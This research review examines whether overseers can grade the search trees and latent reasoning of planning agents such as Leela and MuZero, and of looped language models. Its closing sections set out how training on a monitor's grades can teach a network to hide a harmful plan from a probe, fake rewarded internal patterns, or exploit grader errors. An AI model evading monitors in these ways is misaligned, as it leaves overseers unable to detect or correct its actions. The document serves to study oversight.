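Turning Leela's search back on gives an overseer positions to grade, but the search may not determine the move. In a planner like Leela, the policy prior may favour one move so strongly that the search only confirms it. The search may instead overturn the prior, as in the five-simulation example, where the prior favoured A and the agent played B. Computation inside the network, such as Leela's look-ahead, may also determine the move by shaping the prior and the value estimates that the search relies on. If the prior decides the move, an overseer can grade the search tree carefully without influencing the agent. The same is true of grading look-ahead if a later layer overrides it.

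### How strongly the prior holds the search

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out how the prior and the tree share the decision in AlphaZero and MuZero. They show that the share of visits each action receives approximates the set of probabilities y that maximises:

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ Σ p(a) log( p(a) / y(a) )

The first sum is the average value of choosing actions with probabilities y, given the mean values Q from the search. The second sum is zero when y equals the prior p and grows as the two move apart. The weight on the second sum is:

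λ = c √N / (K + N)

Here N is the number of visits so far, K is the number of actions, and c is the exploration constant. The influence of the prior, λ, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the search gets longer.

In the five-simulation tree, λ is 0.40 at the end of the search. The table compares the formula's result with the actual visits, then shows what the formula would give after 800 simulations.

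| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Share of visits after 5 simulations | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Formula, 5 simulations | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Formula, 800 simulations, same mean values | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Formula, 800 simulations, equal mean values | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The last row matters most to an overseer. If the search finds no difference between A and B, the visits reproduce the prior, however large the tree. The overseer would see 800 nodes, but the agent would have played the same move without them. For B to overtake A, its mean value must exceed A's by at least 0.8λ, which is 0.32 after 5 simulations and 0.035 after 800. If A's prior were 0.99, the required difference after 800 simulations would rise to 0.086.

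Visit counts also respond slowly to new information. Grill and colleagues point out that after the search finds a good leaf, many more simulations may be needed before the counts reflect it. They built a variant of MuZero that replaces visit counts with the exact solution of the formula. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, the variant did much better than MuZero with 5 simulations per move and slightly better with 50.

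This variant would also respond faster to a grader. In the earlier example, the grader subtracted 1 from B's value after the search had finished, but B still had more visits than A. The exact solution would immediately give A a probability of 0.84.

### MuZero without its search

The formula shows when a search can override the prior, but not how often a trained agent benefits from it. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training versions of MuZero that used search for some purposes and not others. Their eight tasks were Ms. Pacman, a simplified version called Minipacman, the Atari game Hero, Sokoban, 9x9 Go, and three simulated control tasks. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

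| Search for training targets | Search to choose actions in training | Search to choose actions afterwards | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, when it gave the prior better targets and led the agent into situations it could learn more from. After training, the prior alone achieved about nine tenths of the full score. Search still improved performance strongly only in Go and in Acrobot, a control task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

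Longer searches didn't change this result. With 625 simulations per move, the agents scored a median of 4.7 percentage points below their usual level, possibly because errors in the learned model built up. Replacing the learned model with the real game raised scores by only about 2 points, except in Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled. But the real game also gave the search information that the agent normally lacks, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

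Deep search was often unnecessary even in training. Looking only two steps ahead produced a reasonably strong prior in Sokoban and Go, the two tasks that seem to need planning most. An overseer who graded nodes ten moves deep might therefore grade the part of the tree that contributed least. Similarly, Guei and colleagues found that MuZero played Gomoku well although its trees contained impossible positions.

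However, Hamrick and colleagues measured scores, not individual actions. Two agents can earn the same score while often choosing different moves, so a small loss in score doesn't mean that the search rarely changed the action. An overseer concerned about one dangerous action would need to know whether the search changed that particular action.

### When the search still matters

He et al. got a different result. They trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents on each of Cart Pole, a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and the Atari game Breakout. On all three tasks, the agents did substantially better with search than with the policy prior alone throughout training.

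They suggest that the priors in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments may have become nearly optimal, leaving the search little to improve. This is plausible, but Cart Pole is one of the easiest tasks in reinforcement learning, so task difficulty can't be the only reason an agent needs search. Some of the gap may also come from the prior-only agent picking actions at random in proportion to their probabilities, which means it would sometimes take an action that its own network had given a low probability. Always taking the most probable action might have narrowed the gap.

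Their other experiments show that the search depends on the prior even when searching improves the agent's play. The learned model is less accurate for actions the agent would rarely choose, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also gave inaccurate values for the policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search can't identify a better policy if the model gives that policy the wrong value.

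To test the learned model by itself, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior probability and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and worked only partly in Cart Pole. When they restored only the real prior, the search beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout, which suggests that the earlier gain in Breakout came largely from the value network. Besides saving time, the prior evidently keeps the search among actions that the model predicts well.

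The value network can have the same weakness. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with one that examines every action and picks the action with the highest value. In Sokoban, this did substantially worse than using the prior alone, even when the search used the real game instead of the learned model. When the prior rarely proposes an action, the value network also has little data from which to learn what follows that action.

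An overseer may suspect that the search has neglected a good action. Forcing the search to examine that action would add it to the tree, but its value would be one of the least reliable there. The overseer would need an outside source for the value, such as the real rules or a human judgment.

Newer work on robot control suggests that a planner remains important when a task is hard and the agent's policy network doesn't learn to copy the plan. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) examines TD-MPC2, an agent that plans a short sequence of movements with a learned model, carries out the first one, and plans again. In Walker Run, a simulated walking task, the policy network did about as well as the planner. In Humanoid Run and Dog Run, which have more complicated bodies, the planner still did well but the policy network improved little.

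TD-MPC2 trains its policy network to choose actions with high estimated value, but the planner chooses the actions that produce the training data. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) argues that this mismatch causes errors to accumulate, and that the planner then amplifies them. AlphaZero's prior instead learns to imitate the search, which *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) describes as expert iteration. An agent trained this way should depend less on its search in familiar situations, but nobody has tested whether this explains the difference between TD-MPC2 and MuZero.

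The kind of planner also matters. *Dream-MPC* (2026) presents a planner that starts from the prior's proposed actions and adjusts them to increase their predicted value. This planner did at least slightly better than the prior alone, but when used in training on the most complicated bodies, it did worse than a planner that tries many random alternatives. In text-based adventure games, *PriorZero* (2026) credits tree search with giving the agent better training targets and making learning more stable when rewards are rare, which fits Hamrick and colleagues' main finding.

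An overseer can't assume that a search tree decides the action just because the agent has one, or rule this out just because removing the search barely lowers the average score. The tree's influence can also vary between positions, as it does for Leela in puzzles that its network nearly solves.

### Correct look-ahead and the wrong move

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, examines positions in which Leela's network finds the right move in an earlier layer but plays a different one. They use a technique called the logit lens, which zeroes the contributions of all layers after a given one and passes the result through the network's usual output stage. This produces a full set of move probabilities for every layer.

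They used nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, who had studied look-ahead in puzzles the network solves. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which some earlier layer ranks the right move first but the final output doesn't. The comparison set was the 23,601 puzzles that passed the filters for solved puzzles. The network also had to give more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves once the correct moves before it had been played, so it could handle the rest of the winning line.

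The look-ahead still works in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square has an unusually large effect, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. A probe finds the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. In one checkmate puzzle, removing the single attention entry that carries information from the third move back to the first lowers the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead therefore raises the probability of the right move, but not by enough for the network to choose it.

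In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last attention step and loses that rank only in the final step, which processes each square separately. The right move involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

The network's value estimates usually favour the right move. Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the position after the right move and the position after the move it chose. In 97.0% of the puzzles, it predicted a better chance of winning after the right move. Comparing two moves is easier than picking the best of all legal moves by value.

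The network seems to apply a preference for quiet moves that works in ordinary games to positions where it doesn't work. When run on each forgotten puzzle, the search that generates Leela's training targets gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits and ranked it first in 99.4% of puzzles. The training objective would therefore have favored the right move in these positions, but they probably never came up in training.

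### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a preference for safety, because the later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. They tested this by changing the activations h at every square after a chosen layer:

h′ = h + α m v

Here v is a direction of length 1 that strengthens a preference, m is the average size of the activations, and α sets the strength of the change. A negative α weakens the preference. The evaluation terms of an older version of Stockfish define the preferences, and the directions are computed from ordinary games.

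The best setting reduced the emphasis on the opponent's threats just before the last layer. On 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, adding 519 solutions and losing 129. It also recovered 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose the setting. Random directions helped much less.

These results are good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors. But the solution begins with a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, so almost any push towards aggressive moves might help. Sandmann and colleagues found that preferences tied more closely to such moves tended to work better, although three of the four safety-related ones worked better than this alone would predict. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so the steering does more than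 uncover solutions the network had already found. The researchers don't claim to know how the network implements the preference.

Removing the last layer would be a mistake, because it makes the network much stronger overall even though it makes it fail the forgotten puzzles. In a tournament between the layers, the full network earned an Elo rating of 2,268, compared with 1,670 for the moves read just before the last layer.

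### Paying for the correction with search

With enough search, Leela corrects nearly all of these errors. The table shows how often it played the right move at different search sizes, using either the network's normal prior or a prior read just before the last layer. With one node, Leela plays the prior's top move.

| Nodes | Forgotten puzzles, normal prior | Forgotten puzzles, earlier prior | Solved puzzles, earlier prior |
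|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

The first row is zero because of how the researchers chose the puzzles. In the other rows, the move depends less on the prior and more on the tree as the number of nodes grows. With 8 nodes, the normal prior still prevents the right move in nearly half of the puzzles. The search needs 32 nodes with the normal prior to slightly exceed the rate it reaches with 8 nodes and the earlier prior. On the solved puzzles, the normal prior is right from the start, so the last layer reduces the amount of search needed there.

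In a forgotten puzzle, a grader who reads only the look-ahead would approve the sacrifice, but the network would play another move. The grader would be right about the look-ahead, but the grade would be useless for checking the action. In chess, this means a missed win. With a delivery robot, a grader might approve a planned route around the flower bed while a habit formed in ordinary deliveries sends the robot across it.

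A grader can also make the opposite mistake. A grader who dislikes risk might fault the network for planning a sacrifice, and stop the agent, when a later layer was going to replace the sacrifice with a quiet move anyway.

An overseer could catch some of these cases by comparing the plan with the proposed action before the agent acts. If the look-ahead supports one move and the output gives another, the overseer could order a longer search or grade the action separately. Leela's value estimates could provide a similar warning. But the overseer would first need to know how often these signals disagree when the chosen move is sound, because a monitor that raised an alarm in most quiet positions would be of little use.

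### Editing, deleting and predicting from a plan

In the forgotten puzzles, patching and removing attention entries show that the look-ahead influences the output, but it doesn't decide the move. Before calling a plan causal, an overseer therefore needs to test which action the agent takes as well as how that action's probability changes.

The most direct test is to edit the plan and see whether the action changes to match. In the five-simulation tree, changing the −0.6 is enough to redirect the search, but in a tree of 800 simulations the researcher would usually have to change many values below a move. A grader's penalty also edits the plan, so the test measures fairly directly whether grades can affect the agent.

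Bush and colleagues tested this in the Sokoban network by writing a longer route into its memory, and the agent followed it. The patching experiments on Leela are weaker tests because they damage a plan without replacing it with a chosen alternative. Steering Leela away from safe play changes its moves, but it edits a general preference rather than a plan. A good test would specify in advance which new action the edited plan should produce, and compare the result with the effects of same-sized edits elsewhere in the network.

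A researcher can test whether a tree search changes an agent's actions by switching the search off, having the agent choose from its prior, and counting how many actions change. If 95 out of 100 stay the same, the search changed only five. This test doesn't measure whether grades on the tree could affect the other 95. When the tree and the prior both favour action A, deleting the tree changes nothing, but a large penalty on every value below A could make the agent choose B.

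Deletion is harder to interpret inside a network. Sandmann and colleagues took forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the right move ranked first just before the last layer. They then removed the attention entry that carries information from the third move back to the first. In 29.9% of these puzzles, the right move no longer ranked first at that point. In the others, different parts of the network may have carried the same information, or the move may have had enough support without it. Deleting more of the network would block more of the routes this information could take, but it would also be more likely to break something unrelated.

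The remaining test is to show a person or a program only the plan and ask them to predict the action. This is trivial for AlphaZero if the plan includes the visit counts at the root, because the agent plays the most visited move. The predictor should therefore see only what the overseer intends to grade, such as the principal variation or a sample of leaf values. The predictions should also be more accurate than those made from the prior alone.

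Suppose the look-ahead in Leela's network was right in every solved and forgotten puzzle. Predicting that the network would always play the move its look-ahead supports would then be correct in 23,601 cases and wrong in 8,648, an accuracy of 73%. This figure isn't an estimate for ordinary games, because the filters determine the proportions of solved and forgotten puzzles.

Accurate predictions wouldn't prove that the plan caused the action, since a commentary written after the decision could predict it perfectly. Failed predictions are more informative because they show that something outside the plan affects the choice. The test is most useful in positions where the plan and the prior favour different actions, because when they agree, a monitor could succeed by reading either one. Leela's forgotten puzzles would make a good test set, since a monitor that reads only the look-ahead would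 predict the winning sacrifices instead of the network's mistakes. To predict the mistakes, it would have to read what decides the move.

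## What happens when grades on planning are used for training?

Suppose an overseer has a monitor that reads the computation that determines an agent's move. The monitor works on the current network, but training on its grades would change the network. Whether the monitor keeps working depends on how the overseer uses the grades.

### Choosing a plan, training the policy and training the representation

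An overseer can use a grade to choose among plans at decision time, to train the agent's policy, or to train the representation that the grader reads. In the five-simulation tree, applying the grader's penalty to B during the search gives A four visits and B one, so the agent plays A. If the overseer does nothing more with the grade, the network stays the same, and any probe fitted to its activations works as well as before.

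If the agent also trains on this search, the policy target becomes 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, compared with 0.4 and 0.6 without the grade. The prior then moves towards A. This loss depends only on the network's output, so it doesn't favour any particular reading of the activations. But training changes the weights, so the activations may drift from the patterns the probe learned to recognise.

Training on grades of a plan can change the representation that the grades are based on. If engineers add the cost network trained on human judgments to MuZero and train the whole model to lower its predicted costs, the delivery robot could learn to choose a route around the flower bed. But training could also change the dynamics function so that the model predicts intact flowers after the robot crosses the bed, even though the robot would still trample them.

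The risk to readability therefore rises the more directly the grade affects the activations. Using the grade to choose a plan doesn't change them, using it to train the policy can change them as a side effect, and using it to train the representation optimizes them to produce a good reading. The danger comes from rewarding favourable readings rather than accurate ones. Guei and colleagues' decoder also shaped MuZero's latent states, but its loss rewarded correct pictures, whatever they showed.

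In AlphaZero, using a grade to choose moves without also training on it takes some effort, because the search that chooses the move also supplies the policy target. A grade meant to block one move therefore also trains the network, unless engineers leave that search out of the training data. In Atari, the grade would also affect MuZero's value target through the search's average value. Subtracting 1 from each of the three simulations under B after the search would lower that average from 0.16 to −0.44.

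No published experiment seems to have trained a MuZero-style agent on human grades of the nodes in its search tree. *Feedback-Based Tree Search for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the search's own earlier results as feedback rather than human grades. The closest tests use language models that do part of their reasoning in latent states. Like the Sokoban network, these models run the same layers several times before producing an output, and each pass produces numbers instead of a sentence.

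### Choosing among latent trajectories

The language model Huginn-3.5B starts from random noise and runs a block of layers 32 times before it writes an answer. Different noise produces a different sequence of latent states, or trajectory, for the same question. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) trained a classifier to predict from a trajectory whether the answer would be right. The classifier scored a trajectory that led to a right answer above one that led to a wrong answer close to 100% of the time on SVAMP, a set of school mathematics problems, and around 80% of the time on MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks.

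Their method, also called Latent Thinking Optimization (LTO), samples several trajectories and uses the classifier's score r to choose among them. It picks a trajectory at random and accepts it with probability:

exp( (r − r_max) / β )

Here r_max is the highest score in the sample, and β sets how strict the choice is. If the best trajectory scores 0.9 and another scores 0.6, the method accepts the second 5% of the time when β is 0.1 and 55% of the time when β is 0.5. As β approaches zero, the method always takes the top-scoring trajectory. Du and colleagues warn that this works well only with a nearly perfect classifier, because the method can select trajectories that the classifier has wrongly scored highly. For example, if one trajectory in 100 is wrong but outscores every right one, the chance of choosing a wrong answer is at least 18% when picking the best of 20 and at least 63% when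 picking the best of 100.

They compared LTO with the unaided model and five other methods, including majority voting and two ways for the model to correct itself.

| Test | Huginn alone | Best other method | LTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.6% | 34.2% | 38.5% |
| GSM-Symbolic (variants of GSM8K) | 26.5% | 28.1% | 30.5% |
| SVAMP | 51.7% | 52.4% | 53.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 50.0% | 50.7% | 51.7% |
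| MBPP | 27.8% | 28.8% | 29.9% |

The method also worked on ordinary language models when the researchers treated each layer as a step. Llama-2-7B improved from 22.3% to 38.9% on GSM8K, while majority voting reached 27.5%.

Du and colleagues label a trajectory correct if it leads to a correct answer, so all 32 steps share one label instead of being judged separately. The classifier is therefore closer to AlphaZero's value estimate than to a grader who checks a proof.

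On SVAMP, the classifier separates right from wrong trajectories almost perfectly, but using it to choose between attempts adds only 2.1 percentage points. This may be because it mostly recognises which questions Huginn can answer, which doesn't help to choose between attempts at the same question. Classifiers trained on CommonsenseQA also improved the mathematics results, which suggests that they detect something general, such as confidence, more than errors in arithmetic.

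LTO never changes Huginn's weights, so it can't make the latent states harder to read. It also can't show what would happen to them if the classifier's scores were used as a training reward.

### Spreading one reward over every loop

Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, trained two versions of Ouro, a looped language model that runs the same layers several times before producing each token. Ouro can turn its latent state after any loop into probabilities for the next token, although it normally uses only the state after the last loop.

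Their baseline is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. The model attempts each problem several times and earns a reward r of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO then computes an advantage for each attempt:

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, using only the probabilities after the last loop. The new method, Reward Latent Thought Trajectories (RLTT), uses the probabilities after every loop. For each token, it increases:

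A · Σ ωₜ log Pₜ(token)

Pₜ is the token's probability after loop t, and the weights ωₜ add up to 1. Both methods trained on the same mathematics problems for 140 steps. The table gives results for the larger model, which has 2.6 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RLTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.6% | 79.0% | 86.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 6.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
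| BeyondAIME | 5.0% | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| GSM8K | 93.6% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.7% | 19.7% | 38.4% |

The AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, has only 30 problems a year, so the gain for 2024 means ten correct answers instead of five. On the four harder mathematics tests, RLTT beat GRPO by an average of 10.9 percentage points with this model and 5.8 with the 1.4-billion-parameter one. On GSM8K, the smaller model scored slightly lower with RLTT (90.3%) than with GRPO (91.7%).

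Part of RLTT's advantage comes from shorter answers. Williams and Tureci found that models trained with GRPO often reached the length limit before finishing hard problems. But RLTT still scored higher on MATH-500 when they raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, twice the training limit.

Despite the paper's title, the labels again come from final answers. In a correct attempt, every token gets the same advantage at every loop, even a token in a mistaken step that the model later recovered from. The results hardly depended on how the researchers distributed the weights, so the method doesn't require identifying which loop was useful. RLTT assigns credit for a known result to the steps that led to it, but it doesn't supervise the process, because nobody checks whether a step was sound.

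RLTT probably changes what an overseer could read from the loops. In successful attempts, it pushes every loop towards the token that the last loop produced. The RLTT model beat the GRPO model at every number of loops, with the largest margins at one or two loops. An overseer reading the loops in order might therefore see the final token sooner and find fewer differences between loops that could count as steps.

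### Grading a draft from each loop

*LSRL* (Ren, 2025) came closer to supervising latent steps. Ren decoded Huginn's latent state into text after each of eight loops, and GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, graded each text for its logic and progress towards the solution. Ren then trained Huginn on 500 GSM8K problems with these grades and a reward for the final answer.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA |
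|---|---|---|---|
| 8 loops, no reinforcement learning | 13.5% | 5.6% | 24.1% |
| 8 loops, reward for the final answer only | 14.5% | 6.3% | 24.6% |
| 8 loops, final answer and step grades | 17.8% | 6.9% | 26.1% |
| 32 loops, no reinforcement learning | 24.9% | 11.2% | 28.0% |

The step grades account for about three quarters of the improvement on GSM8K. They hardly helped a version with four loops, perhaps because its early states contained too little to grade.

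The grader's instructions include the correct answer, so these grades are only partly independent of the outcome. The texts are also complete attempts at the problem, so the grader judges what Huginn would have written if it had stopped at that loop, rather than what that loop contributed to the next.

Step grades can outweigh the final answer even when they are given a smaller weight. Ren gives the final answer a weight of 0.7 and the step grades a weight of 0.3, and describes this as favouring the outcome. But the published formula adds the step grades over all eight loops with little discounting, so they can contribute up to 2.3. A wrong answer whose drafts all score 0.8 would earn 1.85, more than the 1.63 for a correct answer whose drafts all score 0.4.

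Ren also argues that the latent states become easier for people to follow, since the grader scores clear explanations higher. The evidence is one problem about a man who turns trees into tables. Before training, the text from the first loop was mostly repeated phrases. After training, it included the correct calculation that 30 trees yield 750 planks. This is encouraging, but one example can't show how often training makes the states more readable, or whether the later loops use what the text describes.

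### Explaining latent reasoning in language

*Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, by Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), trains a model to translate its own latent states into words. Their method, Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning (SELR), sums two losses. The answer loss trains the model to answer a question after producing a few latent states. The explanation loss trains the same model to reconstruct a written solution from those states without seeing the question.

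On GSM8K, a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way answered 42.5% of questions correctly using six latent states. Without the part of training that matches each state to one written step, accuracy fell to 38.0%, although it rose on SVAMP. Making latent states explainable therefore doesn't have to reduce performance. The same model was still much more accurate, at 64.1%, when it wrote out its reasoning in more than 150 tokens.

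The evidence that the explanations match the computation is much weaker. In a version of the method for questions about images, GPT-4o rated from 0 to 1 how well each explanation agreed with the model's answer. The best variant averaged 0.53 when the answer was correct and 0.24 when it was wrong. Zhao and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the explanations reflect real reasoning. But the model learned to reproduce correct solutions, and a correct solution will agree with a correct answer even if the model reached that answer in another way.

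An example from Zhao and colleagues shows that the decoded explanation and the model's answer can disagree. A ship sails for three hours at 10 miles per hour and returns at 6 miles per hour. The explanation correctly calculates a distance of 30 miles and a return time of five hours, but the model answers two. The training allows this because the explanation depends only on the latent states, while the answer can also draw on the question. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes latent states decodable but does not guarantee transparency.

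A stronger test would be to edit a latent state and check whether the explanation and the answer change together. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did part of this test in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* by editing latent states in other latent-reasoning models and checking whether the answers changed.

| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all the latent states | 10.7% |
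| Rotate an early state towards the answer | 21.5% |
| Adjust an early state to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Replace the latent states with those from another problem | 2.5% |
| Replace written reasoning with that from another problem | 95.0% |

Chang and colleagues also found that a simple linear map could recover much of the content of written steps from the latent states, and concluded that the states are faithful, compressed versions of those steps. The edits show that the states can influence the answer, but about nine in ten answers stayed the same without any latent states. Even a perfect translation of the states would therefore often leave out what decided the answer. Written reasoning had far more influence in the same kind of test.

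### Training against the reader

The most direct danger is that training changes the probe's reading without changing the plan. Suppose engineers penalise the delivery robot whenever a probe detects a planned route across the flower bed. The robot's network can avoid the penalty by planning another route, or by representing the same route in a way the probe doesn't detect. The second option keeps the faster delivery. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training favours any change that increases the total reward.

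This could happen more easily when the probe's reading is only loosely tied to the action. In the Sokoban network, using a probe to edit the agent's route rarely changed the next move on hard levels, so training could probably alter that reading with little harm to the agent's performance. The path channels are a better target, because changing them changes the agent's moves more often. But a causal connection found before training may weaken during it. Leela's network holds some facts in several layers, so a network could stop using the copy that a probe reads and rely on another.

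*Silence the Judge* (2026) derives a training reward from language models' internal states, which removes the need for a separate judge. In the models it studies, the last hidden states of correct attempts form dense clusters, while those of wrong attempts are scattered, and the reward is based on this difference. However, these clusters formed before anything rewarded them. Once they are rewarded, a model might learn to produce the same pattern for wrong answers.

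Ren reports that a model trained on step grades could sometimes earn reward for reasoning that its grader had overrated.

### Protecting the reader and what it costs

Engineers could train on one probe's grades and keep a second probe out of training. If the first probe indicates that a route is safe and the second doesn't, the disagreement warns the overseer. However, the agent then learns nothing from the second probe, which may be the better one. The two probes also need to read different parts of the network or learn from different labels, because otherwise the same change could fool both. The second probe gradually loses its independence if designers use it to decide which models to keep. If they discard every model that fails the check and train new ones until one passes, they select for models that the probe can't catch.

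Another option is to retrain the reader as the agent changes. Ren suggests labelling new outputs and updating the grader every few rounds of training. For the Sokoban network, the labels would be easy to get because they come from the agent's later moves, and a refitted probe might detect a planned route that the network had started to encode in other activations. But the robot would have to cross some flower beds, at least in simulation, to provide examples of the plan that the probe should detect. The agent's moves also provide no labels for plans it considered and rejected. Each update also changes the reward, so the agent has to learn a changing objective, and training against the new probe puts the agent under the same pressure as training against the old one.

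Engineers could also grade only at decision time and never train on the grades. *Latent Reward Steering* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on a frozen language model, Open-Reasoner-7B. Its grader, like the one for Huginn, learned from final answers. While the model writes, the grader scores its latent state, and the method adjusts the state to raise a low score. The method also intervenes when the model gives its previous token a low probability.

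This improved accuracy on all six tests, including from 79.4% to 83.8% on MATH-500. But in a sample of 398 answers, it corrected 17.3% and turned 7.8% from right to wrong. When the researchers adjusted every state, not just the doubtful ones, accuracy on AMC23, another mathematics test, fell from 50% to 45%. An adjustment can exploit the grader's errors even though the weights never change.

Grading at decision time also takes computation for every decision, and the agent doesn't learn from its mistakes. If a robot proposes the same harmful route 1,000 times and the grader catches 99% of the proposals, ten get through. Training might have stopped the robot from proposing the route most of those 1,000 times. For AlphaZero, engineers would also have to leave graded searches out of the training data, so the network would learn nothing from the searches in which people had objected to its plans.
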